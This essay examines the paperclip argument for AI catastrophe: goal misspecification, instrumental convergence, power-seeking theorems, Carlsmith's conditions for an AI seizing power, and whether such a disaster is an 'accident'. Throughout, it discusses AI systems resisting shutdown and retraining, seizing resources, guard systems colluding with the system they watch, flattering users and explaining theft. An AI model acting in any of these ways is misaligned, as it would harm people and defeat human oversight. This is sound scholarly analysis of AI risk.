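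Pinker's point about engineers is harder to answer. They give a car brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, and they test things before relying on them. Russell replied in the Future of Life Institute debate that any set of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that the designers' ranking will always leave something out. Nobody listing human values thinks to include the colour of the sky, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. As for testing, Intel tried its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic.

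Russell also had a real example, from a Facebook exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun told him that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about optimising for clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. So a capable company had made this mistake on a global scale. It also noticed and changed course, which is how Pinker expects engineering to work. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings.

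### Petersen's ethical superintelligence

Pinker relies on engineers to give a machine the right goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might work out the right goal for itself. He starts by showing that making paperclips is a vague goal. It is unclear whether staples count, whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or snaps on first use, and whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. Programmers cannot answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

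Petersen admits that learning a final goal looks impossible. The machine needs a standard for judging one version of its goal better than another, and that standard then seems to be its real final goal. His solution is coherence, or how well all the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together. Coherence can guide the machine without being a goal itself. A coherent agent must also cooperate with its future selves. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the machine will see both as continuing the same project.

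Petersen then extends the reasoning back in time. The machine's designers are its predecessors in the project, so it will interpret "paperclip" in the light of why they wanted paperclips. Even a mad scientist's goals connect to those of other people. So the machine has to find the goal that best fits everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step in Petersen's argument is the doubtful one. A machine needs its successors to share its goals, because otherwise they will not pursue those goals, but it does not need to share its predecessors' goals. People know that natural selection gave them their appetites because those appetites led to children, and many of them use contraception without feeling incoherent. Yet Petersen needs this step, because coherence alone will not produce kindness. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point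 that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. The machine in Petersen's argument also reasons about which goal to have, whereas a training algorithm can change a system's goals without giving it any reason.

Petersen calls this the best story he can concoct and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He makes an exception for simple goals. If somebody could specify one type of paperclip exactly, including its alloy and tolerances, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal and "we would still be in serious trouble".

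### Language models and moral knowledge

Developers could try to give the machine the goal of doing what people mean. The traditional objection was that they would have to set this goal while the machine was still too simple to understand it. By the time it understood, it would already be pursuing whatever goal they had actually given it, and would have no reason to correct the mistake.

Language models have weakened that reply. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that models trained first on a vast amount of human writing have to learn very early what concepts like honesty and harmlessness mean. Developers can then build on that understanding when they shape a model's behaviour, although a model can learn what honesty means without having honesty as a goal.

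Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base a more optimistic argument on language agents. Such an agent combines a language model with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. The model reads the files, decides what to do and updates them. An owner can therefore write the goal in plain English instead of translating it into a reward. Unlike the key collector, the agent can also tell an end from a means. Carlsmith's estimates imply roughly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from misalignment if people build human-level AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should reduce such estimates by about a factor of ten.

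Thorstad tried a version of this argument on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

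The answer is some evidence against the popular stories' picture of a literal-minded machine. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when it had something to gain, since a con man could pass the same test. Thorstad makes a similar point, that bad goals are hard to detect because a system that wished to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

The readable files have a similar weakness. They record the goal the agent was given, but its actions depend on a language model, and developers use rewards to train language models too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that models trained on human approval tend to adjust their answers to match the user's likely views. They also mention InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that explained how to steal without getting caught. It seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the help did harm. Neither failure has to result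 from a misunderstanding of what flattery or theft is. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list as a challenge to alignment the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours, so Goldstein, at least, does not consider the matter settled.

### How wrong the goal has to be

Thorstad's main objection is about the degree of misalignment. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but not in a way that would worry anyone. Small errors like this are probably common. The paperclip argument depends on a system so badly misaligned that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal.

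Thorstad describes two ways a system's goal might be wrong. In catastrophic underweighting, the system gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it may give this considerable weight, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the loss. He argues that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to what the argument needs, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. He expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as they do in people.

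He is right about the examples. An agent that hoards useless keys shows that training can produce a wrong goal, but not that it produces goals a system would kill for. But whether a small error stays small also depends on how hard the system pursues its goal. Russell's worry about the sky was that an optimiser will push anything its designers left out of the goal to an extreme if doing so helps even slightly with the goal they gave it.

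Swamping depends on the shape of the goal in the same way. Suppose a machine scores one point per paperclip and loses 10²⁰ points if humanity loses control of its future. The Earth contains about 2 × 10²⁷ grams of iron, so at a gram each the machine could make enough paperclips to outweigh the penalty 20 million times over. If its score were instead the logarithm (to base 10) of the number of paperclips, all the Earth's iron would earn it only about 27 points, and a penalty of 30 would be enough to protect us. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against systems whose goals have diminishing returns or that do not maximise at all, and considerably weaker against the machine in the story.

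Underweighting is harder to assess. Developers cannot reward a system for declining to take over the world, because they never give it a real chance to take over. Its attitude to disempowering humans has to generalise from what it learns in smaller matters, such as telling the truth and leaving other people's files alone. Most people generalise in this way easily. The key collector failed to generalise in a much easier case, from a place with many chests to a place with few, although it had never been given any text about what chests are for.

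## Why most goals might favour gaining resources

A machine with the wrong goal could be harmless. If it wanted only to count the grains of sand on one beach, it could do so for centuries without disturbing the people there. Instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, is meant to explain why it would also seek resources beyond the beach.

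Omohundro set out the idea in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom gave it its standard form four years later. Nobody has to program the drives into a machine, because they follow from planning for almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney lists the main ones that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed. For the sand counter they would work like this:

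- Survival: once somebody switches the machine off, it counts nothing.
- Keeping its final goal: if somebody changed its goal to counting shells, it would count less sand.
- Resources: more cameras and computers would make the count faster and more accurate.
- Information and better reasoning: both would help it find grains it had missed.
- Open options: it may not yet know which way of counting is best.

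Tarsney thinks that many and perhaps all of these are forms of power, by which he means the ability to influence what happens.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's 2012 statement has two halves. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad doubts that the second half follows from the first, and adds that even the second half is too weak to predict a disaster. He separates three claims:

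1. Power would help with most goals.
2. Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, which Thorstad thinks is partly because most people find the idea rather unappealing.

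Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. Suppose the sand counter also wants to respect the wishes of the people who run the beach. Staying switched on against their orders would serve one goal and damage the other, so we cannot tell what the machine would do until we know how much weight each goal has. A catastrophe would also badly damage many goals. A machine that wanted to run the best hotel in Brighton would need guests, though it might still want to control them.

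A maximiser with a single goal has no such conflicts, so it would pursue almost anything useful to that goal. The dispute is about how far this conclusion applies to other agents.

### Power as a number

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used a theorem to answer some AI researchers' suggestion that fears about power-hungry machines come from treating machines like people. The agents in the theorem have no humanlike instincts, only a goal and a perfect plan for achieving it.

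The model resembles a one-player board game with a finite number of states as its squares. In each state, the agent can take actions that lead to other states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number, the reward that the agent collects whenever it is there. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. Turner and colleagues consider only optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

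Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 8 two steps away is worth 2 if γ is 0.5, and about 7.84 if γ is 0.99. A patient agent, one whose γ is close to 1, gives far more weight to where it ends up than to what it passes on the way.

Let V*(s) be the largest discounted total that the agent can collect starting from state *s*. This depends on the reward function, because a good place to stand for one goal may be a bad place for another. But some places are good for many goals. Somebody with money is well placed to do all sorts of things, and somebody in handcuffs can do hardly any of them. Turner and colleagues therefore define the power of a state as its average attainable value over many reward functions:

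POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

### Shutdown or three rooms

Suppose an agent must turn either left, which leads to shutdown, or right, which leads to a hall with three doors. Behind each door is a room that the agent can never leave. Every state has an independent random reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

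A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. It can end up in shutdown or in one of the three rooms, and each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so the agent turns right 75 per cent of the time. The hall also has more power than shutdown. Its power is 3/4, the average of the best of three random rewards, while shutdown's is 1/2, the average of a single random reward.

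Less patient agents also care about the reward in the hall, which is no better on average than the reward for shutdown. Turning right is optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.25γ.

| Discount rate γ | Chance that turning right is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.75% |

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no particular reason to avoid shutdown, because the tendency to keep options open comes from caring about the future.

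The result so far assumes random rewards. Turner and colleagues avoid that assumption by defining "most reward functions" differently. They start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 is on shutdown in six of them and in one of the rooms in the other 18, so a patient agent prefers a room in those 18 cases. Most reward functions favour an option, in this sense, if at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative, whichever rewards we start with.

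The original theorem guarantees only that the side with more options gets at least as many votes as the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a stronger version. If the larger set of outcomes contains *n* separate copies of the smaller one, it gets at least *n* times as many votes, which gives the three rooms their three-to-one majority.

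Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is waiting on the left, most reward functions make it optimal to go right in the long run, because the agent can do more while it is alive. This is true even though hardly any of those reward functions resemble the game's real scoring system.

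This is not true by definition. In another of their examples, one move leads to a state with more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals.

Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for agents that plan perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, conditions that real systems do not meet. They infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, but only "conjecture" that the agents would go on to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorem therefore covers survival and keeping options open, but not whether a paperclip maximiser would take the Earth's iron.

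### Nine harmless rooms

Thorstad criticises the method of counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If the designers replace shutdown in the small case with nine harmless rooms, the agent has twelve possible places to end up, nine of them harmless. By the same reasoning as before, a very patient agent with random rewards goes to a harmless room 75 per cent of the time. This reverses the prediction without giving the agent kinder goals or making the other three rooms less attractive.

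Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible answers, both awkward. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy solution. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in one room is much like counting them in another, and would value all nine rooms about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means giving up the counting of outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive.

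Dreamland works better as an objection than as a safety measure. In the model, nobody can close the nine rooms. A real Dreamland would run on computers that need electricity, so an agent that valued what happened there would have a reason to stop people from cutting the power. But that reason comes from facts about electricity and the agent's goals, not from the number of rooms.

Thorstad's other objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who robs old ladies, but this hardly shows that Thorstad is lucky not to be a robber. Suppose he also values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, 18 favour a crime, the same majority that favoured the three rooms. That doesn't mean he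 was likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing wasn't a random draw from those arrangements.

Even if the counting argument worked, it would not by itself show that a catastrophe would follow. An agent has power in the argument's sense when it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, to drink green tea or to save the whales. Thorstad accepts that some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to rule anyone.

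### What counting leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, noting that AI designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so we know more about a future system's goal than the vote takes into account. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A theorem that ignores those choices can show at most that designers should use some judgement.

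The model also treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but a system trained with rewards may not be trying to get reward at all. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier blog post about the theorem. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models of this one-player kind.) He still considered the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treated reward functions so unrealistically. He thought the later work with Tadepalli was more realistic about them.

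Thorstad reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's finding that, if we assume very little about the designers, we can predict only that agents would tend to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow did not find that they would tend to seek power over people. He points out that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

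This weaker result is still a concern for developers, because a system that protects its current goals has some reason to resist retraining, which is how they would correct those goals if they were wrong. But resisting correction is far less extreme than dismantling the planet.

Another theorem deals with resources directly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined a universe divided into separate regions. A superintelligent agent cares about what happens in some of them and moves resources around to get the highest total score. As Thorstad summarises the result, the agent does not mind draining a region it doesn't care about, and prefers to do so if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. This formalises Yudkowsky's line about having another use for your atoms. But it assumes that the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, and the main dispute is over whether real systems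 would be.

### Systems that people can point at anything

The defenders' best reply drops the assumption that the decision-maker plans perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument can apply even when the decision-maker is not optimal, or even sensible. One that picks its destination at random also ends up in one of the three rooms 75 per cent of the time. Their theorem instead requires retargetability, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. It therefore does not apply to an agent that chooses shutdown whatever its settings.

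"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" illustrates the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. Suppose a player who plans perfectly gives each item a value and wants to finish with whichever single item is worth most. If the key is worth most, the player can stay in the first room. If we swap the key's value with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet, the player has to leave. So at least three times as many ways of assigning the values make the player leave as let it stay.

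An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever reward it was given. A later one, Go-Explore, could explore well enough to solve the game. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because part of what makes them better is that people can use them for more things. On this view, simple systems have not tried to avoid shutdown because they could not learn how, so their good record does not show that more capable systems will be safe.

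This improves on the original argument by considering who chooses a system's tasks. A developer may train a system carefully, but millions of customers then decide what to use it for, and the company can hardly vet every task. Because a capable system is useful for many things, somebody will probably give it a task for which more power would help.

A system's motivation includes more than its task, however. GPT-4o accepted Thorstad's task of curing cancer but refused to give people tumours. Customers can switch such a system from medicine to accountancy without changing what it refuses to do. Turner and Tadepalli say their results need not worry us if the system shares human interests. They also make an exception for systems whose settings change only their actions and not the outcomes they bring about, though they expect such systems to be less useful.

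The reply shows that a system can seek power without being perfectly rational. But to show that a particular system would seek power, we still need to know what stays the same when its task changes.

### Easy to please and hard to please

Tarsney asks what we could predict about a maximiser if we knew nothing about its goal. He replaces rewards with a tree of choices and chance events that leads to different outcomes. In this model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

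A maximiser with a random goal is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. Survival roughly fits, because a machine that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off. Free information fits too, because the machine can ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is easy to please scores 1 for nine of the outcomes and 0 for the other. An agent that is hard to please scores 1 for only one outcome and 0 for the other nine.

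| Agent | Expected score if it rules out one outcome | Expected score if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent uses its influence to avoid the one thing it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent uses it to pursue the one thing it likes. No single answer to which option gives more power predicts both choices. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could avoid this problem. Without some information about an agent's goals, we often cannot use the theory to predict what it will choose.

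The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would let any maximiser, easy or hard to please, choose the outcome it liked best, so it could not do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A maximiser might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it, unless its prospects were already very good or the sacrifices were too great. In a world more like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more power rules out a quiet life, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

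One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. One friend's power can come at another's expense once they want different things and stop deferring to one another. A machine with badly wrong goals would want different things from us and would not defer to us.

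### What would make power-seeking worthwhile

Tarsney assumes a maximiser. Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets out the conditions any AI system would have to meet before it sought power over people as a means to something else. He groups them under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require that the system can make and compare plans, and that its behaviour follows from them. A language model might be able to write a plan for a burglary without that plan guiding its behaviour. The system must also be consistent enough to carry out its plan later, and the plans it considers must include one for gaining power.

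The motivation conditions are that the system cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and over a period long enough for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to break into another company's computers, even if they would help a lot, but one helping a business grow over five years has plenty of time.

Carlsmith thinks current AI agents already meet many of these conditions, because companies want systems that can run long projects. He is less sure about the incentives. Even if power would be useful to a system, it has reason to seize power only if its best plan for doing so is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative.

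His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job. If *p* is her chance of success, she does it when

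p × (value of success − cost of the route) − (1 − p) × cost of failure > value of carrying on as before

As an example with invented scores, suppose her present life scores 0, the money and new life 60, lying and stealing −20, and getting caught −100. With an even chance of success, the left side is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100, or −30, so she stays honest. She would turn to crime if her chance of success rose above about 71 per cent. But if lying and stealing scored −70, she would stay honest even if success were certain, because the money and new life would not make up for the lying and stealing.

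Carlsmith concludes from this that developers can work on what a system wants or on what it can do, and that neither has to be perfect. Similarly, society prevents most theft partly by teaching children that stealing is wrong and partly by locking things up.

### Whether the system could prevail

The paperclip argument also requires a system that can overcome the people who try to stop it. Tarsney's and Carlsmith's arguments suggest that the answers to two questions, whether the system would want to take over and whether it could, depend on each other.

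Suppose a system could easily take over the world by many different methods. The risk of failure would hardly deter it, because it would almost certainly succeed. Its scruples about particular methods would matter less too, since it could look for one it doesn't object to. If the employee minds lying and stealing, she might find a legal loophole. The choice then depends only on whether the system prefers having taken over to the best alternative, and even a slight preference is enough. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk seems convincing because it assumes this extreme case.

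An AI's motive therefore depends partly on its ability to prevail, so anyone who estimates the risk premise by premise should not treat the two as independent. Good behaviour from a weak system is also limited evidence about how a strong one would behave, since the weak system may have refrained because it would probably have failed.

Easy success removes fear and lets a system avoid the particular methods it objects to. But a system might object to ruling over people at all, and easy success would not make power more attractive to it, because every successful plan ends with the system in charge. Thorstad's robber would need only an opportunity, whereas Thorstad himself finds world domination unappealing even as a gift.

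Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not certain, that a system could have such an advantage if AI capabilities rise very fast. By the time the first superintelligence arrived, many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist. Some would be inside the same company, where they could improve its computer security and watch the new system for signs of trouble. Unless AI development had become very centralised, rival companies would also have powerful systems.

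This makes an easy victory for one machine less likely, but people would then depend on the guards. The guards might cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch, or several systems might each stop taking instructions and pursue their own ends without conspiring. Less dangerous tools could provide some protection, since checking a program for hidden weaknesses or judging whether a single action looks suspicious does not require a machine with long-term goals. Even so, Carlsmith expects that on the present path humanity will come to depend both on successfully restricting what AI systems can do and on the systems choosing not to seize power when they have a real chance.

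Thorstad's criticisms apply with most force to the claim that capable systems in general will seek power. No theorem establishes this, and we can't infer which goals training will produce from what most possible goals would favour. The paperclip argument makes a narrower claim, about systems that pursue a badly wrong goal with few limits, and this is much easier to defend. Such a system has little reason not to seek power, and the easier power is to gain, the weaker its motive needs to be. Tarsney, who is unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe, remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. The sceptics' best hope is that training reliably produces systems that do not want to rule us, even when they easily could.

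## In what sense the catastrophe would be an accident

Suppose the paperclip argument is right. A company builds a very capable system with a badly wrong goal, and the system takes what people need to live. Nobody at the company wanted this. Minsky would have called it an accident, and so would many AI safety researchers, but others think that calling it an accident understates the company's responsibility.

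### Three definitions

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave a widely cited definition of accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job or, if its reward depends on there being no mess, switch off its own vision so that it sees none. They deliberately chose modest examples because much of the public discussion had been about superintelligent machines with the wrong goal, which they thought could lead to imprecise speculation.

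"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later describes an accident slightly differently, as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". A result can be unintended without being unexpected. When a hotel overbooks, its managers don't intend to turn guests away, but they know they will sometimes have to. The difference hardly matters when a robot breaks a vase, but it matters a great deal when a company has warned the public that its product might kill everyone.

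Neither version clears the designers of blame. Amodei and colleagues trace accidents to people who choose the wrong objective, are careless about how the system learns, or make other technical mistakes. But their scheme classifies accidents by where the technical process went wrong, so it has no place for a manager who releases a system too early because a competitor is about to do the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the scheme's categories with real cases to look for what such frameworks miss.

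Safety engineers can use "accident" more broadly. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines an accident as an "undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss". The loss need not be a death. Engineers working on a probe to an icy moon listed as one accident that a later mission might mistake microbes from Earth for native life. Leveson's lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, change "or" to "and" but explicitly include intentional losses, such as security breaches. By this standard the paperclip catastrophe is an accident whatever the machine intended, because the people with a stake in the system did not want it. But a terrorist attack using AI could be an accident too, so the definition cannot separate misalignment from misuse.

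In ordinary speech, "accident" can also mean that nobody is to blame. In 2016 the Associated Press told journalists to avoid the word for car crashes where someone has claimed or proved negligence, because some readers might think it exonerates the driver. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster said it had no objection to the word in such cases.

Surveys suggest that the word "accident" is a fairly weak hint that an event could not have been prevented. *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (Girasek, 1999) surveyed 943 American adults by telephone. It found that 83 per cent associated the word with preventability and only 26 per cent thought fate controlled accidents, although 71 per cent thought accidents could not be predicted. The word most strongly conveyed a lack of intention, since only 4 per cent thought people caused accidents on purpose. Girasek's later paper,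 *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. In two of them, replacing "accident" with "injury" did not change people's views about whether such events were preventable.

The Rutgers Bloustein School's *Research: News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* describes an experiment that seems to suggest the opposite. Readers of a news story blamed the pedestrian much less when the researchers wrote "crash" and made the driver the focus of the sentences. But the researchers made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect, if any, came from avoiding "accident".

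AI researchers and most of the public therefore agree that "accident" means at least that the people responsible for the system did not intend the harm. Whether they foresaw it and whether they are to blame are separate questions.

### Why some researchers chose the word

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explained the appeal of the word "accident" in a reply to Krueger's *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a blog post that attacks the word. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Byrnes wants to distinguish a machine that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He finds that, even after he has corrected them 25 times, many people hear only the second version, which sounds like something that could really happen,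 whereas the first sounds like science fiction.

*Proposal*, another forum post from 2023, recommends "accident risk" for the same reason and compares AI to heavy machinery. People who hear the phrase will think of car crashes and factories, and may ask whether the machine needs more testing. The post argues that society treats heavy machinery more sensibly than AI, because with machinery it does not accept good intentions or one expert's brilliant safety plan as enough. Its author therefore expects the word "accident" to make people demand more of developers. One reader replied that an accident might explain how the machine came to exist, but that what followed would be more like a war.

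### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, expects the word to have the opposite effect. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers foresaw the danger, or should have.
2. A known side effect is not an accident.
3. Calling the catastrophe an accident therefore excuses the developers.
4. It also hides the pressures that led them to take the risk.

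Krueger does not think "misuse" is any better, because it suggests a villain whose technology worked exactly as intended. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he says, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit. In a note added to *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, he says he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.

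Developers may have been wrong about the danger, but they can hardly claim that nobody foresaw it. In 2023 Krueger initiated a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, a 2026 interview with Mattila, he says that the chief executives of the leading AI companies signed it. Developers might still fail to predict the particular fault that causes a disaster, but Krueger does not consider that an excuse.

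The second premise is true only of side effects that are certain or nearly so. A man who blows up an airliner for the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but nobody would call their deaths an accident. Harm that was only a known risk can still be an accident. Airlines know that aeroplanes sometimes crash, but a crash is still an accident. Byrnes gives the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives through the front door of IKEA. The word "accidentally" sounds natural here, although the risk was obvious.

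The line between a risk and a certainty blurs when many people take the same risk. Suppose ten laboratories each take an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Each laboratory could truthfully say that it expected its own project to go well, even though a catastrophe somewhere was more likely than not.

Most replies to Krueger were about whether the word "accident" excuses anyone. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, associates it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which he thinks is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, though he agreed that the word suggests less blame when nobody is deploying a product. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, compared the word to a child's excuse for breaking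 a vase. Byrnes replied that the parents would probably say the child should have been more careful, which blames the child while accepting that it was an accident.

These examples show that people can blame somebody for an accident, but the word may still affect how much blame they assign. The child says "it was an accident" because it reduces the blame. Byrnes agrees, and thinks the child is asking for much less blame than if they had broken the vase on purpose. Girasek's surveys also give Krueger some support. Most people surveyed thought accidents were unpredictable, which is what Krueger thinks the word wrongly implies about AI.

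Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, objected instead that "accident" sounds minor. People use it for breaking a plate, and he called destroying a universe "something a bit worse than that".

Krueger's last premise is about structural risk, his term for the danger from competition and other pressures. He told Mattila that the danger is probably more social than technical, because companies may build ruthlessly profit-seeking systems just to stay competitive. But Shah thought "structural" excuses people more than "accident" does, because it suggests that the structure was at fault rather than any particular person or organisation. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the word "accident"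 excuses developers, because his worry now seems to be that it focuses too much attention on them.

### From mishap to intention

One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". The definitions of these legal terms vary between legal systems, but rough definitions are enough to separate cases that the word "accident" groups together.

| | What the developer foresaw | What the developer accepted |
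|---|---|---|
| Mishap | No serious risk, and a careful developer would not have foreseen one either | No serious risk |
| Negligence | Less than a careful developer would have foreseen | No serious risk knowingly |
| Recklessness | A serious risk | The risk, without a good enough reason |
| Intention | The harm | The harm, as a goal or as a means to one |

A developer who does not want the harm but is practically certain it will happen comes close to intending it, like a man who blows up an airliner without wanting the passengers to die.

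Bensinger disliked the word "recklessness" because he thought researchers who didn't feel reckless would decide the warning was about somebody else. He also thought it would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the machine's properties. The scale avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what people knew and accepted rather than how they felt. Warnings, risk estimates and meeting minutes can often show what they knew and accepted.

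A bridge collapse is a mishap if the steel had a flaw that no available test could have found. It is negligence if the engineer forgot to allow for the weight of lorries, and recklessness if an inspector reported cracks and the owner kept the bridge open to collect the tolls. Newspapers might call all three an accident, and the wreckage might look much the same, so to tell them apart an investigator has to find out what each person knew.

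The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is harder to classify. Byrnes notes that President Carter's commission had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more general lesson, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes and criticises. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so closely linked that trouble spreads quickly. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

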